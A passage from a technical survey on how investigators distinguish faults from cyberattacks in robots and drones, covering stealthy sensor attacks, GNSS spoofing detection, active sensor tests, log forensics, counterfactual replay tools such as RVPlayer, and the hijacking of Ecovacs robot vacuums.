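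Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, account for faults and attacks that occur at the same time. They run one estimator on the machine and another at the control centre. A worn motor affects both estimates equally, so their difference stays at zero. If someone alters a command on its way to the machine, the machine's estimator uses the altered command while the control centre's uses the original, so the two estimates diverge.

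This comparison is promising for remotely operated robots, but the evidence so far comes only from simulations. It works only if the attacker does not control every link between the two estimators. It also cannot detect false signals that enter at the sensor, such as a laser pulse fired into a LiDAR, because both estimators then receive the same wrong reading. A difference between the estimates shows that data changed in transit, but a failing radio could also cause such a change.

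### How well an attack can hide

A careful attacker may avoid setting off an alarm. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes an experiment in which a ground robot had to visit four points at 0.15 metres per second while avoiding an area marked with red tape. Two versions of an attack falsified the robot's heading measurements. In both, the robot drove into the forbidden area, and a detector that checked the size of the residuals did not respond.

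Two further tests checked whether the residuals still looked random, and each raised more alarms during one of the two attacks. For example, when the robot is working normally, a residual is positive about as often as it is negative, so the chance of 20 positive residuals in a row is about 1 in a million if the readings are independent. A run of small errors in the same direction can therefore reveal an attack, but a sensor mounted slightly crooked can produce the same pattern.

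Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, work out how well an attack on a machine's commands can hide from any possible detector. They compare the measurements during an attack, $\tilde{y}$, with those from normal operation, $y$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of an attack when an attack is really under way. To count as $\epsilon$-stealthy, an attack has to satisfy

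$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \frac{1}{k}\, D\!\left(\tilde{y}_1^k \,\|\, y_1^k\right) \le \epsilon$$

where $k$ is the number of measurements. In plain words, each new measurement adds at most $\epsilon$ to the evidence on average.

The attacker who favoured customer visits gave away 0.044 per incident by the same measure. If each measurement gave away as much, a robot that takes 100 measurements a second would build up evidence against an attacker by a factor of 50 in less than a second. To stay below that factor for six and a half minutes, an attacker on this robot must keep $\epsilon$ to about 0.0001.

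Hiding that well limits the damage an attacker can do. Bai and colleagues prove that an attacker who leaves no statistical trace cannot make the controller's predictions less accurate. For small values of $\epsilon$, their formula implies that the largest possible increase in the squared prediction error grows roughly with the square root of $\epsilon$, so an attacker who cuts the evidence to a hundredth can still cause about a tenth of that increase. The proof covers linear systems with normally distributed noise and excludes machines that can move internally without changing their measurements.

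This definition still lets evidence accumulate, so a detector may eventually find the attack if it runs long enough. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which limits the total evidence however long the attack lasts. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the total divergence cannot exceed about 0.01, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. The paper shows that such attacks are possible against a large class of nonlinear systems. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) applies the same definition to perception-based controllers, such as those that use cameras.

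These results compare an attacked machine with a healthy one. After an accident, an investigator already knows the robot was not healthy and needs to determine whether it was faulty or under attack. The relevant divergence is therefore between the measurements under attack and those under a fault. This divergence can be zero even if the attack does great damage, because the fault would have done the same damage. So the result that a perfectly hidden attack is harmless does not carry over to a fault-mimicking attack, one whose effect on the measurements matches that of a natural fault.

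### Power and distortion in satellite signals

Some sensors provide better evidence because physics limits what an attacker can do to them, and satellite navigation is the best example. A receiver compares the incoming signal with its own copy of the satellite's code and shifts the copy in time until the two match. The strength of the match forms a symmetrical peak when plotted against the shift, and the receiver uses the peak's position to calculate how long the signal has travelled.

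An echo from a building, known as multipath, adds a second, later peak and makes the combined peak lopsided. If nothing blocks the direct signal, the echo is weaker. In simulated city streets, the echo's power averaged 21 decibels below the direct signal's, or less than 1 per cent of it.

*GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring* (Wesson, Gross and colleagues, 2017) studies a type of spoofing attack in which the false signal first lines up with the real one and then gradually drags the receiver away from it. To do this reliably, the false signal has to be about 10 per cent stronger than the real one. As the two signals' peaks separate, they visibly distort each other. The spoofer can avoid this distortion by drowning out the real signal, but then the total power rises suspiciously.

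| Condition | Received power | Distortion of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Normal | Little |
| Multipath | Close to normal | Slight to moderate |
| Spoofing | Raised | Strong while the false signal pulls away |
| Jamming | Raised, often strongly | Little |

Wesson and colleagues built a detector from these two measurements and tested it on 27 recordings of clean signals, echoes, spoofing and jamming. They treated one particularly subtle attack separately. During the other attacks, the detector raised an alarm at every measurement. It raised no false alarms on clean signals, but in streets with many echoes it mistook 0.57 per cent of the measurements for spoofing. An alarm, whether for spoofing or jamming, was therefore about 175 times as likely under these attacks as under ordinary echoes.

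The detector was much worse at telling the two kinds of attack apart. It recognised all the jamming but also labelled 82 per cent of the spoofing measurements as jamming. This mistake makes little difference to how a receiver should respond, since it should discard its position in either case, and the researchers deliberately set a low penalty for it. The distinction matters more to an investigator, because solar radio bursts and badly adjusted transmitters can also raise the received power, whereas a consistent set of false satellite signals seldom arises by accident.

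An investigator can learn more from the sequence of labels than from any single label. In one recorded spoofing attack, the detector first reported jamming, switched to spoofing about a minute later as the false signal pulled away, and returned to jamming when the two peaks no longer overlapped. A steady jammer would not normally produce this pattern.

In the subtle attack, the spoofer partly cancelled the real signal before replacing it. The detector labelled 24 per cent of the measurements as harmless, but it still caught the attack on every satellite soon after the false signal began to pull away from the real one. Wesson and colleagues consider such an attack very difficult outside a laboratory, because the spoofer needs to know the signal's path to the receiver to within centimetres.

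When a building blocks the direct signal to a robot in a city, the echo can be stronger than the direct signal, and the detector can no longer reliably distinguish the echo from weak spoofing. The researchers therefore excluded moments when the direct signal was heavily weakened. In the worst simulated streets, with satellites low in the sky, this removed up to 90 per cent of the data.

They also cut short bursts of unintentional jamming out of the city recordings, because the detector would have correctly reported them as jamming even though nobody was attacking the receiver. The 0.57 per cent therefore excludes such bursts, and the false alarm rate on a real delivery route could be considerably higher. *Maximum-Likelihood Power-Distortion Monitoring for GNSS Signal Authentication* (2017) develops the approach further with a different statistical method. After a failed drone show, a recording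 of the raw signal could narrow down the type of interference, but not its purpose.

### A classifier for corrupted data

When attacks and malfunctions can't be clearly distinguished by physics, researchers can train a neural network to tell them apart. *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2025) does this for image recognition. In split computing, a device with a small processor runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the intermediate results to a server, which runs the rest. A self-driving vehicle could use split computing to detect obstacles. If the intermediate results arrive corrupted, the cause may be the device's hardware or an attacker.

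The researchers used 50 images and a standard image recognition network. To simulate hardware faults, they flipped bits in up to 10 per cent of the values the device sends. To simulate attacks, they changed each image slightly, step by step, in the direction that most altered the intermediate results, until the network misidentified it. They trained a second, smaller network to tell the two kinds of corruption apart.

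The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 75.91 to 93.91 per cent across five ways of compressing the data, with an average of about 85 per cent. The classifiers were also biased towards labelling cases as attacks, which the researchers suspect may be due to the small number of images.

Half of the corrupted examples came from attacks, but attacks are probably much rarer in practice. Suppose they cause 1 in 50 corruptions, and the best classifier is equally accurate for attacks and malfunctions. When it labels a corruption an attack, the likelihood ratio is 0.939/0.061, or about 15, which raises the probability of an attack from 2 to 24 per cent. With the weakest classifier, the probability rises to only 6 per cent.

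These figures also depend on the attacker ignoring the classifier, which is the only case the researchers tested. The classifier would probably fail against an attacker who knows about it. The simulated faults and attacks look very different. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a number can turn 0.5 into a figure with 39 digits, while the attack makes many small changes. But an attacker who controls the radio link could flip bits as a hardware fault would. If those flips follow the same distribution as the hardware faults, no classifier can do better than guess.

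This disguise gives the attacker less control, because random bit flips cause random mistakes and the attacker may want a specific one. But someone who only wants the robot to fail can try many fault-like patterns in advance and send one that works. A more precise attacker could include the classifier in the calculation and search for a change that misleads both networks at once.

Suppose that, as a result, the classifier recognises only 10 per cent of attacks and still mislabels 6 per cent of faults as attacks. An "attack" verdict is then less than twice as likely after an attack as after a fault. A "fault" verdict is 0.96 times as likely after an attack as after a fault, so it is almost no evidence. The method may be useful for sorting routine failures, but a "fault" verdict should not end an investigation if someone had a motive to attack the robot.

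### Testing a sensor with a secret signal

All the methods so far analyse whatever data the sensors deliver. A robot can also do something unpredictable and check whether its sensors respond correctly. An attacker who does not know what the robot will do next will find it much harder to fake the right response.

In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small secret random signal to its commands. This is mainly meant to detect replay attacks, in which someone feeds the controller old sensor readings to hide what the robot is doing. The old readings look normal but do not reflect the new random signal.

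For example, a wheeled robot might randomly drive 1 centimetre per second faster or slower than planned, with a new choice every tenth of a second. Let $\Delta_k$ be this change, $y_k$ the measured speed and $p_k$ the planned speed without the change. The controller computes the average

$$c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k\,(y_k - p_k)$$

$c$ is close to 1 if the sensor is working and the wheels follow the commands at once, and close to 0 if the readings are a replay, because replayed readings are unrelated to $\Delta_k$. With sensor noise of 5 centimetres per second, a single reading is of little use. After 400 readings, or 40 seconds, the random error in $c$ falls to $5/\sqrt{400} = 0.25$, and the two cases are easy to tell apart. A stronger signal would give a faster answer but make the robot's movements rougher.

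A sensor can also fail this test because of a fault, since $c$ is close to 0 if the sensor is stuck at its last value or if the motor no longer responds to small changes. Taheri and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier method that modulates the control signal to expose hidden attacks, because it can mistake a fault for an attack.

If the controller has stored the random signal, investigators can compare the suspicious readings with the signal from earlier hours or days. If the readings match yesterday's signal, they are a recording from yesterday. A stuck sensor or weak motor cannot explain that, but a software error that resends old data could.

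Shoukry and colleagues developed a different active test, called PyCRA, for sensors that emit energy and measure what comes back. The sensor switches off its transmitter for a few milliseconds at random moments, and its reading should then fall to zero. To avoid detection, an attacker sending a false signal has to notice the silence and stop too, which no physical device can do instantly.

The researchers built a magnetic wheel-speed sensor of this kind, mounted it beside a toothed ring from a Mazda RX-7, and used a second coil to simulate the attacker. When the sensor took 10,000 readings a second, PyCRA detected the attack reliably if the attacker's coil needed about 500 to 700 microseconds to stop emitting. At 30,000 readings a second, 100 to 200 microseconds were enough. According to the researchers, commercially available coils strong enough for such an attack take much longer to stop.

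An attacker also has to guess when the silence ends, and starting again too early gives the attack away. If this happens in only 1 per cent of the tests, the chance of exposure after $K$ tests is at least

$$1 - 0.99^K$$

which is 63 per cent after 100 tests and 95 per cent after 300. PyCRA makes the guess harder by switching the transmitter back on at reduced strength. At half strength, the attacker needs four times as long to notice the change with the same reliability.

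Wheel-speed sensors matter for safety because anti-lock brakes depend on them. In a simulation by the same researchers, a car braking on ice skidded off the road after an attacker made one wheel appear to turn more slowly than it did. They expect PyCRA to work for ultrasound, radar and optical sensors as well, but did not test it on them. On a LiDAR, it would help against an attacker who sends laser pulses but cannot follow the random pauses.

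Shoukry and colleagues attribute any signal that arrives during the silence to an attacker. That inference is too strong for a robot in a busy place. In a warehouse, the signal could come from another robot's LiDAR, and near a strong motor it could be electrical interference. The test can show that energy came from somewhere else, but not that anyone sent it to deceive the robot.

The sensor's age can also cause a false alarm. After the transmitter switches off, the sensor's own signal takes time to fade, so PyCRA subtracts the remaining signal that its model predicts. Suppose the model predicts a fall to 37 per cent in 7 milliseconds, but an old sensor takes 9 milliseconds to fall that far. After 7 milliseconds, its signal is still at 46 per cent, and the 9-percentage-point difference looks like a signal from an attacker who was slow to stop. The researchers acknowledge that ageing and temperature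 make the model less accurate, and suggest recalibrating it. Investigators can also check whether the difference grew slowly over months, which would suggest wear, or appeared suddenly.

Active tests make it hard for an attacker to imitate a healthy sensor, but imitating a broken one is much easier, because jamming a sensor makes it fail every test, just as a burnt-out component would. If the sensor later works normally on the bench, a burnt-out component can no longer plausibly explain the failures, but accidental interference still can.

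## Reconstructing an accident from logs and replay

The cause of a crash can occur days before the first abnormal sensor reading, for example when someone changes a setting between two flights. To find it, investigators need records of what people and programs did to the robot. They can then replay the accident in simulation without one of those actions and see whether the robot still crashes.

### Useful records

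| Record | What investigators can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Whether the robot moved as someone had ordered | Who gave the order |
| Setting changes | When a gain, limit or calibration value changed | Whether the change was sabotage, a mistake or routine tuning |
| Network traffic | Which devices exchanged messages with the robot, and what the messages contained | What happened inside each device |
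| Software versions | Which known flaws the robot had, and whether its programs match the manufacturer's originals | Whether anyone used a flaw |
| Working memory | Which programs and connections were active when someone copied the memory | Most of what ended earlier |
| Raw sensor data | What each sensor delivered before the software combined the readings | Whether the readings were true |

Records are more useful when two devices keep them independently. A drone usually logs the commands it receives, and the operator's ground station logs the commands it sends. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) note in *From Control Model to Program* that comparing the two logs may expose a malicious command, because one that appears only in the drone's log probably came from somewhere else. The comparison fails if an insider sends the command from the real ground station, since both logs then match.

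A robot's software version shows which fixes the robot had received, but not whether they worked. Kim and colleagues found four bugs in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source control program for drones, that were still exploitable after the developers had patched them.

### Joining physical and digital records

At least two methods combine physical measurements with digital records to tell faults from attacks. Researchers tested one on power equipment and the other on water tanks, but neither on robots.

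*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers solar panels, batteries and other small power sources that a utility coordinates by software. Each measurement leaves copies at the device, in the network packet that carries it, and in the log of the utility's program. An analyst checks whether the copies agree and whether the value is unusual compared with normal operation, then traces the value through the program's calculations to look for a result that does not follow from its inputs.

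The researchers worked through five cases, using events they had made up to resemble real ones:

| True cause | Copies of the measurement | Program's calculations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | All three show 1,972,302, far outside the normal range | As expected | Fault |
| False data on the network | 1,156,740 at the device, 1,430,308 in the other two | As expected | False data |
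| Attack on the program's memory | Normal values, but the program's copy differs | Wrong | Memory attack |
| Attack on the program's memory | All three show 1,243,590, which is somewhat unusual | Wrong | Memory attack |
| Equipment fault, and someone alters the packet | 1,972,302 at the device, 1,896,739 in the other two | As expected | False data |

The digital side matters in the first and fourth cases because the three copies agree on an unusual value, and only the program's calculations distinguish the fault from the attack.

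In the last case the verdict is wrong, because the fault caused the failure and the attacker changed the packet only to mislead the analysis. The method correctly detected tampering but wrongly treated it as the cause. An investigator would make the same mistake by blaming an intruder who was copying camera images when a worn brake failed.

The three copies, like the two estimators that Taheri and colleagues compared, cannot expose a false signal that enters at the sensor itself, so such an attack could be mistaken for an equipment fault. Conversely, a programming error that overwrites the wrong piece of memory could pass for a memory attack.

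The analyst does much of the work in these cases, choosing which part of the program to examine and drawing the final conclusion. Ahsan and colleagues report no accuracy rate, so their cases are closer to worked examples than to a test.

The same comparison could work for a robot arm. If the elbow sensor measured 30 degrees and the controller received 35, something changed the number in between. But investigators can see this only if the robot stores the angle before sending it over the network. They also have to order the records correctly, and a clock that is two seconds off can make a swerve appear to come before the command that caused it. The power study relies on the order of events rather than exact times, so moderate clock errors should do little harm unless they reverse that order.

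*CyPhERS* (Müller, Bao and colleagues, 2023) monitors a water-tank system while it runs. A model predicts the normal value of each tank level and of several features of the network traffic, such as the number of packets a controller receives. When the average prediction error over ten seconds is more than one and a half times the largest seen in normal operation, *CyPhERS* raises a flag. The flag records whether the value was too high or too low and whether the data had frozen or disappeared. Together, the flags form what the researchers call an event signature.

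As a general rule, flags in the physical data alone suggest a physical fault. Flags in both the physical data and the network traffic suggest an attack if a controller has also communicated with an unknown device. Without such a sign of malice, they suggest a failed network device.

The test data came from a laboratory plant with eight tanks and included 20 attacks and nine faults. A leak between two tanks left one too empty and the other too full. An attack that altered the levels two controllers sent each other also left one tank too full and another too empty, so tank levels alone would not have distinguished the leak from the attack. Network traffic stayed normal during the leak, but during the attack both controllers were in contact with an unknown device.

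Some of the dataset's labels were wrong, so Müller and colleagues judged the results by eye and did not calculate an error rate. Their rules also depend heavily on whether an unknown device appears. An attacker who uses a familiar computer or deceives a sensor with a laser may leave no such trace. A technician who connects a new laptop just as a pump fails could also look like an attacker. This problem is probably worse for mobile robots, which encounter new devices far more often than a fixed plant does.

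### An early look at robot memory

Some evidence exists only in a robot's working memory. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on ROS, a popular framework for robot software. A ROS robot runs many small programs called nodes, and at the time a central registry listed where to find each one. Anyone on the robot's internal network could change the registry without a password.

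On a simulated robot, the researchers removed a node from the registry while its program kept running, then copied the memory and searched it. A half-closed network connection pointed to the removed node, and the stored command history contained the exact command and the time they entered it.

The researchers had tested the rule about half-closed connections only in a simple scenario, and an ordinary crash might leave similar traces. The command was in the history because they had typed it on the simulated system itself. An attacker working from another computer would leave that history on the other computer. Memory is also lost when the power goes off, so a bystander who pulls out the battery to stop a thrashing robot destroys this evidence.

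### Replaying a flight with one factor removed

A log may list dozens of commands and setting changes before a crash, most of them harmless. Counterfactual replay tests them by running the accident again with one factor changed. If the accident no longer happens, that factor was one of its causes.

Playing the recorded sensor readings back to the control software is not enough for this, because the readings were taken along the path the drone actually flew. If the software steered differently in the replay, the drone would be somewhere else and its sensors would give different readings.

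Choi, Cheng and Zhang, in *RVPLAYER* (2022), solved this problem for drones and ground vehicles by separating what the motors did from what the surroundings did. They first fit a mathematical model of the vehicle to recordings of normal operation. During each later trip, the vehicle's computer takes the residual between the measured motion and the motion that the motor commands should have produced as its estimate of the disturbance:

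$$\hat{d} = \dot{s}_{\text{measured}} - \dot{s}_{\text{model}}$$

Here $s$ contains the vehicle's position, speed, orientation and rate of turn, and the dot means rate of change. Suppose the motors should accelerate a drone northwards at 2 metres per second squared, but the sensors measure only 0.5. The log then records a disturbance of 1.5 towards the south, which might be wind. The replay applies the same push to a simulated drone at the same moment, whatever the simulated motors are doing. The drone needs no wind gauge, because the method records only the combined effect of all outside forces.

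The log can stay small because the model can regenerate any motion it predicts well. The system records disturbances more often as the prediction error grows, and records them in every round of the control loop once an error exceeds its normal maximum. On a drone with 400 rounds per second, an error at a tenth of that maximum would lead to about 40 records per second. The system always records events such as setting changes, and it stores the position and raw sensor readings twice a second. During the replay, it regularly resets the simulated position to the stored one because small errors would otherwise add up.

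### A changed gain and a gust of wind

Choi and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery drone. An attacker sends it a command that raises the gain of its horizontal speed controller from 0.6 to 5.7. For several days the drone makes its deliveries without trouble, flying straight or in gentle turns, while its operators change other settings for ordinary reasons. It crashes when it has to turn sharply from north to east in a gust strong enough to move large branches.

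A simplified calculation shows why the change could stay hidden for so long. The controller multiplies the speed error by the gain to get an acceleration $a$, and to accelerate sideways a drone has to lean by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g}$$

With speed errors chosen for illustration, the required lean is:

| Situation | Speed error | Lean with gain 0.6 | Lean with gain 5.7 |
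|---|---|---|---|
| Straight flight in calm air | 0.2 m/s | 0.7° | 7° |
| Sharp turn in a gust | 3 m/s | 10° | 60° |

A 7-degree lean is normal for a drone, but at 60 degrees it needs twice its normal thrust to stay at the same height. It also picks up sideways speed so quickly that it overshoots and has to lean just as hard the other way. The real controller has more terms and limits, but this kind of instability brought the drone down.

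Replaying all the recorded events and disturbances reproduced the crash. When the researchers removed the gain change, the simulated drone wobbled and recovered. It also recovered when they kept the new gain but removed the gust. The drone still crashed when they removed an unrelated setting change.

The gain and the gust were both causes by this test, and the replay does not show which mattered more. The investigator has to add that gusts are normal and that a delivery drone should survive them, so the gain is what needs explaining.

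The replay also cannot show that the change was malicious. Kim and colleagues describe an almost identical accident in which the operator raises the gain of a drone's speed controller to make up for a heavier load. The drone flies normally until a scheduled 90-degree turn, then loses control and crashes. Replaying either accident would reveal the same kind of setting change, so investigators would need evidence of who made it and why to tell sabotage from a mistake.

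Removing factors one at a time can miss a cause as well. If an attacker has changed two settings and either one is enough to crash the drone, removing just one leaves the crash in place, so both look harmless. Investigators have to try combinations, and ten setting changes allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024. RVPlayer uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a varied set of combinations and keeps altering and mixing the most promising ones. It searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident and still lets the vehicle complete its mission. Without the second condition, switching the drone off could count as a solution. In 12 tests with altered settings, the search took 112 to 178 replays and half an hour to two and a half hours.

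### How well the replays worked

Choi and colleagues evaluated RVPlayer on six vehicles, four of them real, and on five recordings from self-driving cars. They report that it found the right cause in all 1,194 attacks they studied, with no false positives. Its logging overhead was 6.57 per cent of a simple design's.

The attacks were numerous but not very varied. In 1,146 of them, the researchers added false GPS positions to the five driving recordings and changed mainly the starting time. Only 48 involved drones or ground robots. The false positive result is based on just ten accidents from natural disturbances in the main comparison, none of which RVPlayer mistook for an attack. By the same calculation as for the 42 accident records, ten correct results out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent.

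The best evidence for counterfactual replays comes from a real drone that flew a square course while three of its settings changed. The researchers repeated the flight five times with each of several combinations of these changes, and the replays followed the real paths closely, but the wind was only a light breeze. For the crash in the gust, they compared the altered replays with other simulations, because a real gust cannot be repeated exactly.

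The method's main simplification also matters most in strong wind. The force of the wind on a drone depends on how the drone is moving and leaning, but the replay applies the force from the original flight even if the simulated drone, with its old gain restored, is moving quite differently.

### When a replay does not reproduce the crash

False sensor data need a different procedure, because they also corrupt the log. If someone spoofs the GPS, the logged positions are false, and the simulated drone ends up in a different place from the real wreck. RVPlayer treats this mismatch as a sign of spoofing.

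RVPlayer then looks for the false sensor, starting from the place where the vehicle actually came to rest, which an attacker cannot easily falsify. If the last GPS position matches that place, RVPlayer trusts the GPS and uses its altitude to check the barometer. It next checks the motion sensors against the GPS, and continues this way until it finds a mismatch. If it runs out of trusted sensors, it labels all the remaining ones as spoofed.

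Finding out when the spoofing began is harder, because motion sensors drift. An accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 90 metres after a minute. A false GPS signal that drifts by half a metre per second adds only 30 metres in that time, so the drift can hide it. RVPlayer therefore differentiates the gap between the two positions twice, which turns the accelerometer's growing error back into a constant 0.05. The start of the spoofing then stands out as a spike of height

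$$c\,f_s$$

where $c$ is the speed of the false drift and $f_s$ the number of positions per second. With two positions per second, the spike is 1 metre per second squared, or 20 times the accelerometer's error. The formula leaves out the random scatter of GPS positions, which differentiating magnifies. Independent errors of only 10 centimetres would produce noise about as large as this spike. In the tests, the estimated start was mostly about a second off.

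A failed replay doesn't prove that a sensor was spoofed, because a broken sensor also fills the log with false values. Choi and colleagues nevertheless write that some sensor "must have been spoofed". In their own tests, they flew three drones over a city and degraded the GPS signal in software to imitate the effect of tall buildings. Five flights ended in an accident, defined as a deviation of more than a metre, and RVPlayer identified the GPS as the cause in all five. It gave the same result when the GPS was spoofed. The result correctly identifies the sensor but provides almost no evidence about whether it was attacked or had a bad signal.

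An appendix to the paper extends this inference to a drone that flies into an obstacle it cannot see because an attacker has jammed its camera. The log contains no obstacle, so the replay contains none either, and the researchers count the accident as spoofing because the drone failed to see what it hit. A drone whose camera was blinded by low sun would meet the same condition, as would the Cruise taxi, whose software had lost track of the woman underneath it. Another sensor, such as a LiDAR, can show that the camera missed something, but not why.

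A poor model of the vehicle is less likely to make a replay fail. The estimated disturbance contains everything the model does not explain, including the model's errors, and the replay adds it back in. These errors matter more when the log is too sparse to capture them, or when the investigator changes a factor and the recorded errors no longer fit the simulated vehicle's motion.

This catch-all disturbance can hide the cause of an accident. If a propeller breaks, the drone accelerates less than the model predicts, and the log records the difference as if it were wind. The same happens if malware alters the motor commands after the software has logged them, as in the attacks on the RAVEN II surgical robot. RVPlayer's threat model excludes attackers who take over the control software, but investigators cannot assume that real attackers will not do so.

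| What happened | Does the replay reproduce the crash? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spoofs the GPS | No | GPS |
| Buildings disturb the GPS | No | GPS |
| Someone jams the camera | No | Camera |
| The sun blinds the camera | No | Camera |
| A propeller breaks | Yes | Outside disturbance |
| Malware changes the motor commands after logging | Yes | Outside disturbance |

The researchers tested only the two GPS cases, and the other rows follow from the method's rules. In each pair, an attack and an accident lead to the same verdict. An investigator can still use the verdict to decide what to examine next, such as the wreck for a broken propeller or the radio spectrum for a jammer.

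### Tracing bugs and bad settings

Kim and colleagues built MAYDAY to find errors in a drone's control software. It records which parts of the program ran, finds the controller that first misbehaved and traces the problem to a small section of code. In ten accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs, it located the bug every time, while slowing the control tasks by an average of 3.32 per cent. The researchers state that each accident could have happened by chance or through an attack, since an attacker who knows of a bug can create the conditions that trigger it. MAYDAY assumes that the logs are intact and does not cover physical attacks. It also struggles when wind is involved. In the example of the changed gain, all the controllers looked abnormal within a tenth of a second of the turn, and according to Choi and colleagues, MAYDAY identified the position controller as the source when the fault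 was in the speed controller.

Self-driving cars are harder to replay because other road users react to them. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the surroundings first, to find the object that triggered the accident, and then the car's settings, to find one that could have prevented it. In one simulated accident, a car made an emergency stop behind a red truck in a roundabout because its software estimated the probability that it needed to brake at about 0.2, above the threshold of 0.1. Removing the truck or raising the threshold prevented the stop. The researchers applied the method to 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. For Apollo, a driving system with more than 1,100 settings, comparing the accident with a harmless version of the same scene cut the number of settings to search by an average of 85.8 per cent. Without this step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.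 The method found no faulty setting for two of the 12 types, because the software lacked a needed function. It also cannot find one in cars that use a single learned model from camera to steering wheel. Even when the search finds a setting that would have prevented the accident if changed, the original value may have been a reasonable choice at the time, and the result does not show whether the truck was there by chance or because someone had parked it there on purpose.

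*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses the messages that the parts of a driving system send one another, and does not use repeated replays. The tool identified contributing events in 93.64 per cent of 110 simulated accidents. In a further 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo in which the researchers had planted faults, it was correct for 96.44 per cent of the accidents that began with a wrong prediction and 85.73 per cent of those that began with bad planning. Its output would have been the same if an intruder had planted the faults.

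### Gaps in the record

All these methods need logs, but robots' logs are often incomplete. On a drone, writing to the memory card usually has a low priority because the control loop must never wait for it, so the drone skips log entries when its processor is busy. Choi and colleagues found that 85.6 per cent of the entries were missing from one real flight with two detailed logging options switched on. If such losses affect every kind of entry equally, a single setting change has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing in the log.

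Losses on this scale also make it hard to recognise deliberate deletion. Suppose the log has no entry for a change that someone must have made. If an intruder deleted the entry, it is certain to be missing. If nobody did, it is missing with a probability of 0.856, so the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1}{0.856} \approx 1.2$$

The same gap would have a ratio of 100 on a robot that normally loses only 1 per cent of its log entries. Investigators therefore need to know how complete the robot's logs usually are before they draw conclusions from a gap, unless the log can reveal tampering.

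Logs can also lose old entries, because the software deletes them to make room when the storage card is full. With all message types switched on, an ArduPilot drone writes 5.3 gigabytes a day, so a 32-gigabyte card holds about six days of flight, or less if it also stores video. PX4, another common autopilot, writes 13.82 gigabytes a day and fills the card in just over two days. In the example of the changed gain, the attacker's command could be deleted before the crash. More detailed logging can fill the card even sooner. MAYDAY writes 1.3 gigabytes in half an hour, which would fill the same card in about 12 hours. RVPlayer needed only 0.17 gigabytes a day in that example, so the card would last about six months.

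If the log entry for a setting change is missing, the changed setting may still be on the drone. A drone has to store its current gains, so investigators can read them from the wreck and compare them with a backup or with another drone in the fleet. A gain of 5.7 where the others have 0.6 would stand out. The comparison would not show when the value changed, and it would miss the change if an attacker had restored the old value before investigators looked.

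An attacker can also time false readings to fall between log entries. In one test, Choi and colleagues did this to a drone's rotation readings 25 times a second for half a second. The drone crashed, and the log contained none of the false readings. The replay still exposed the attack, because the recorded rolling motion did not match what the logged data should have produced. From the log alone, though, an investigator could not rule out a loose connector, which would have been just as invisible and caused the same mismatch if it had failed for the same half-second.

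A complete log can still be wrong throughout. If someone spoofs a sensor, the robot records the false values, and more frequent logging only records more of them. Investigators then need evidence from outside the log, such as where the robot came to rest or a bystander's video. They don't know where 191 of the Melbourne drones came to rest, because divers never found them.

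## From a known cause to a proven adversary

A replay can show that a changed gain made a drone crash, but not who changed it or why. To get from the changed setting to an adversary, investigators have to answer four separate questions:

| Question | Evidence in the case of the changed gain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the harm? | Replays with the old and the new gain | Who changed it |
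| Who acted? | The account, key and device that sent the command | Whether someone else was using them |
| Were they authorised? | Work orders, job roles, what the owner had permitted | Whether they meant harm |
| Did they intend harm? | Motive, private messages, repetition, attempts to hide the change | Whether they wanted this particular crash |

Whether a person was authorised to make a change does not establish whether they meant harm. The hurried technician who switched off a robot arm's speed limit had no permission but meant no harm. An employee whose job is to tune the drone's gains is authorised to change them, but is still an adversary if they deliberately choose a value that will bring it down.

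Each step also adds doubt. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that the gain caused the crash. If it did, they are 90 per cent sure that a certain employee changed it, and if both are true, they are 90 per cent sure that the employee wanted a crash. The probability that the employee attacked the drone is then $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent.

### Ecovacs: an attack without a known attacker

Investigators can sometimes establish hostile intent without knowing who acted. In 2024 Daniel Swenson, of Minnesota, heard what sounded like snippets of a voice from his Deebot X2, an Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaner. In the app he saw that a stranger was using the robot's live camera and remote control. According to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024), he took this for a glitch, so he rebooted the robot and changed his password. The problem returned, and this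 time the robot shouted racial slurs.

The slurs ruled out a glitch, because a faulty speaker can crackle and a faulty controller can make a vacuum wander, but neither produces insults in a human voice. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* describes similar incidents that other owners soon experienced. A Deebot X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles, and five days later another in El Paso shouted slurs until its owners unplugged it. The repetition is weaker evidence of an attack than the slurs are, because a bad software update could also make three robots of one model misbehave.

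How the intruders got in is less clear. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an AI-written summary, reports that Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other services. But Android Authority notes that researchers had already warned the company of serious flaws in its robots and app, and journalists at Australia's ABC had taken over a nearby Ecovacs robot by Bluetooth.

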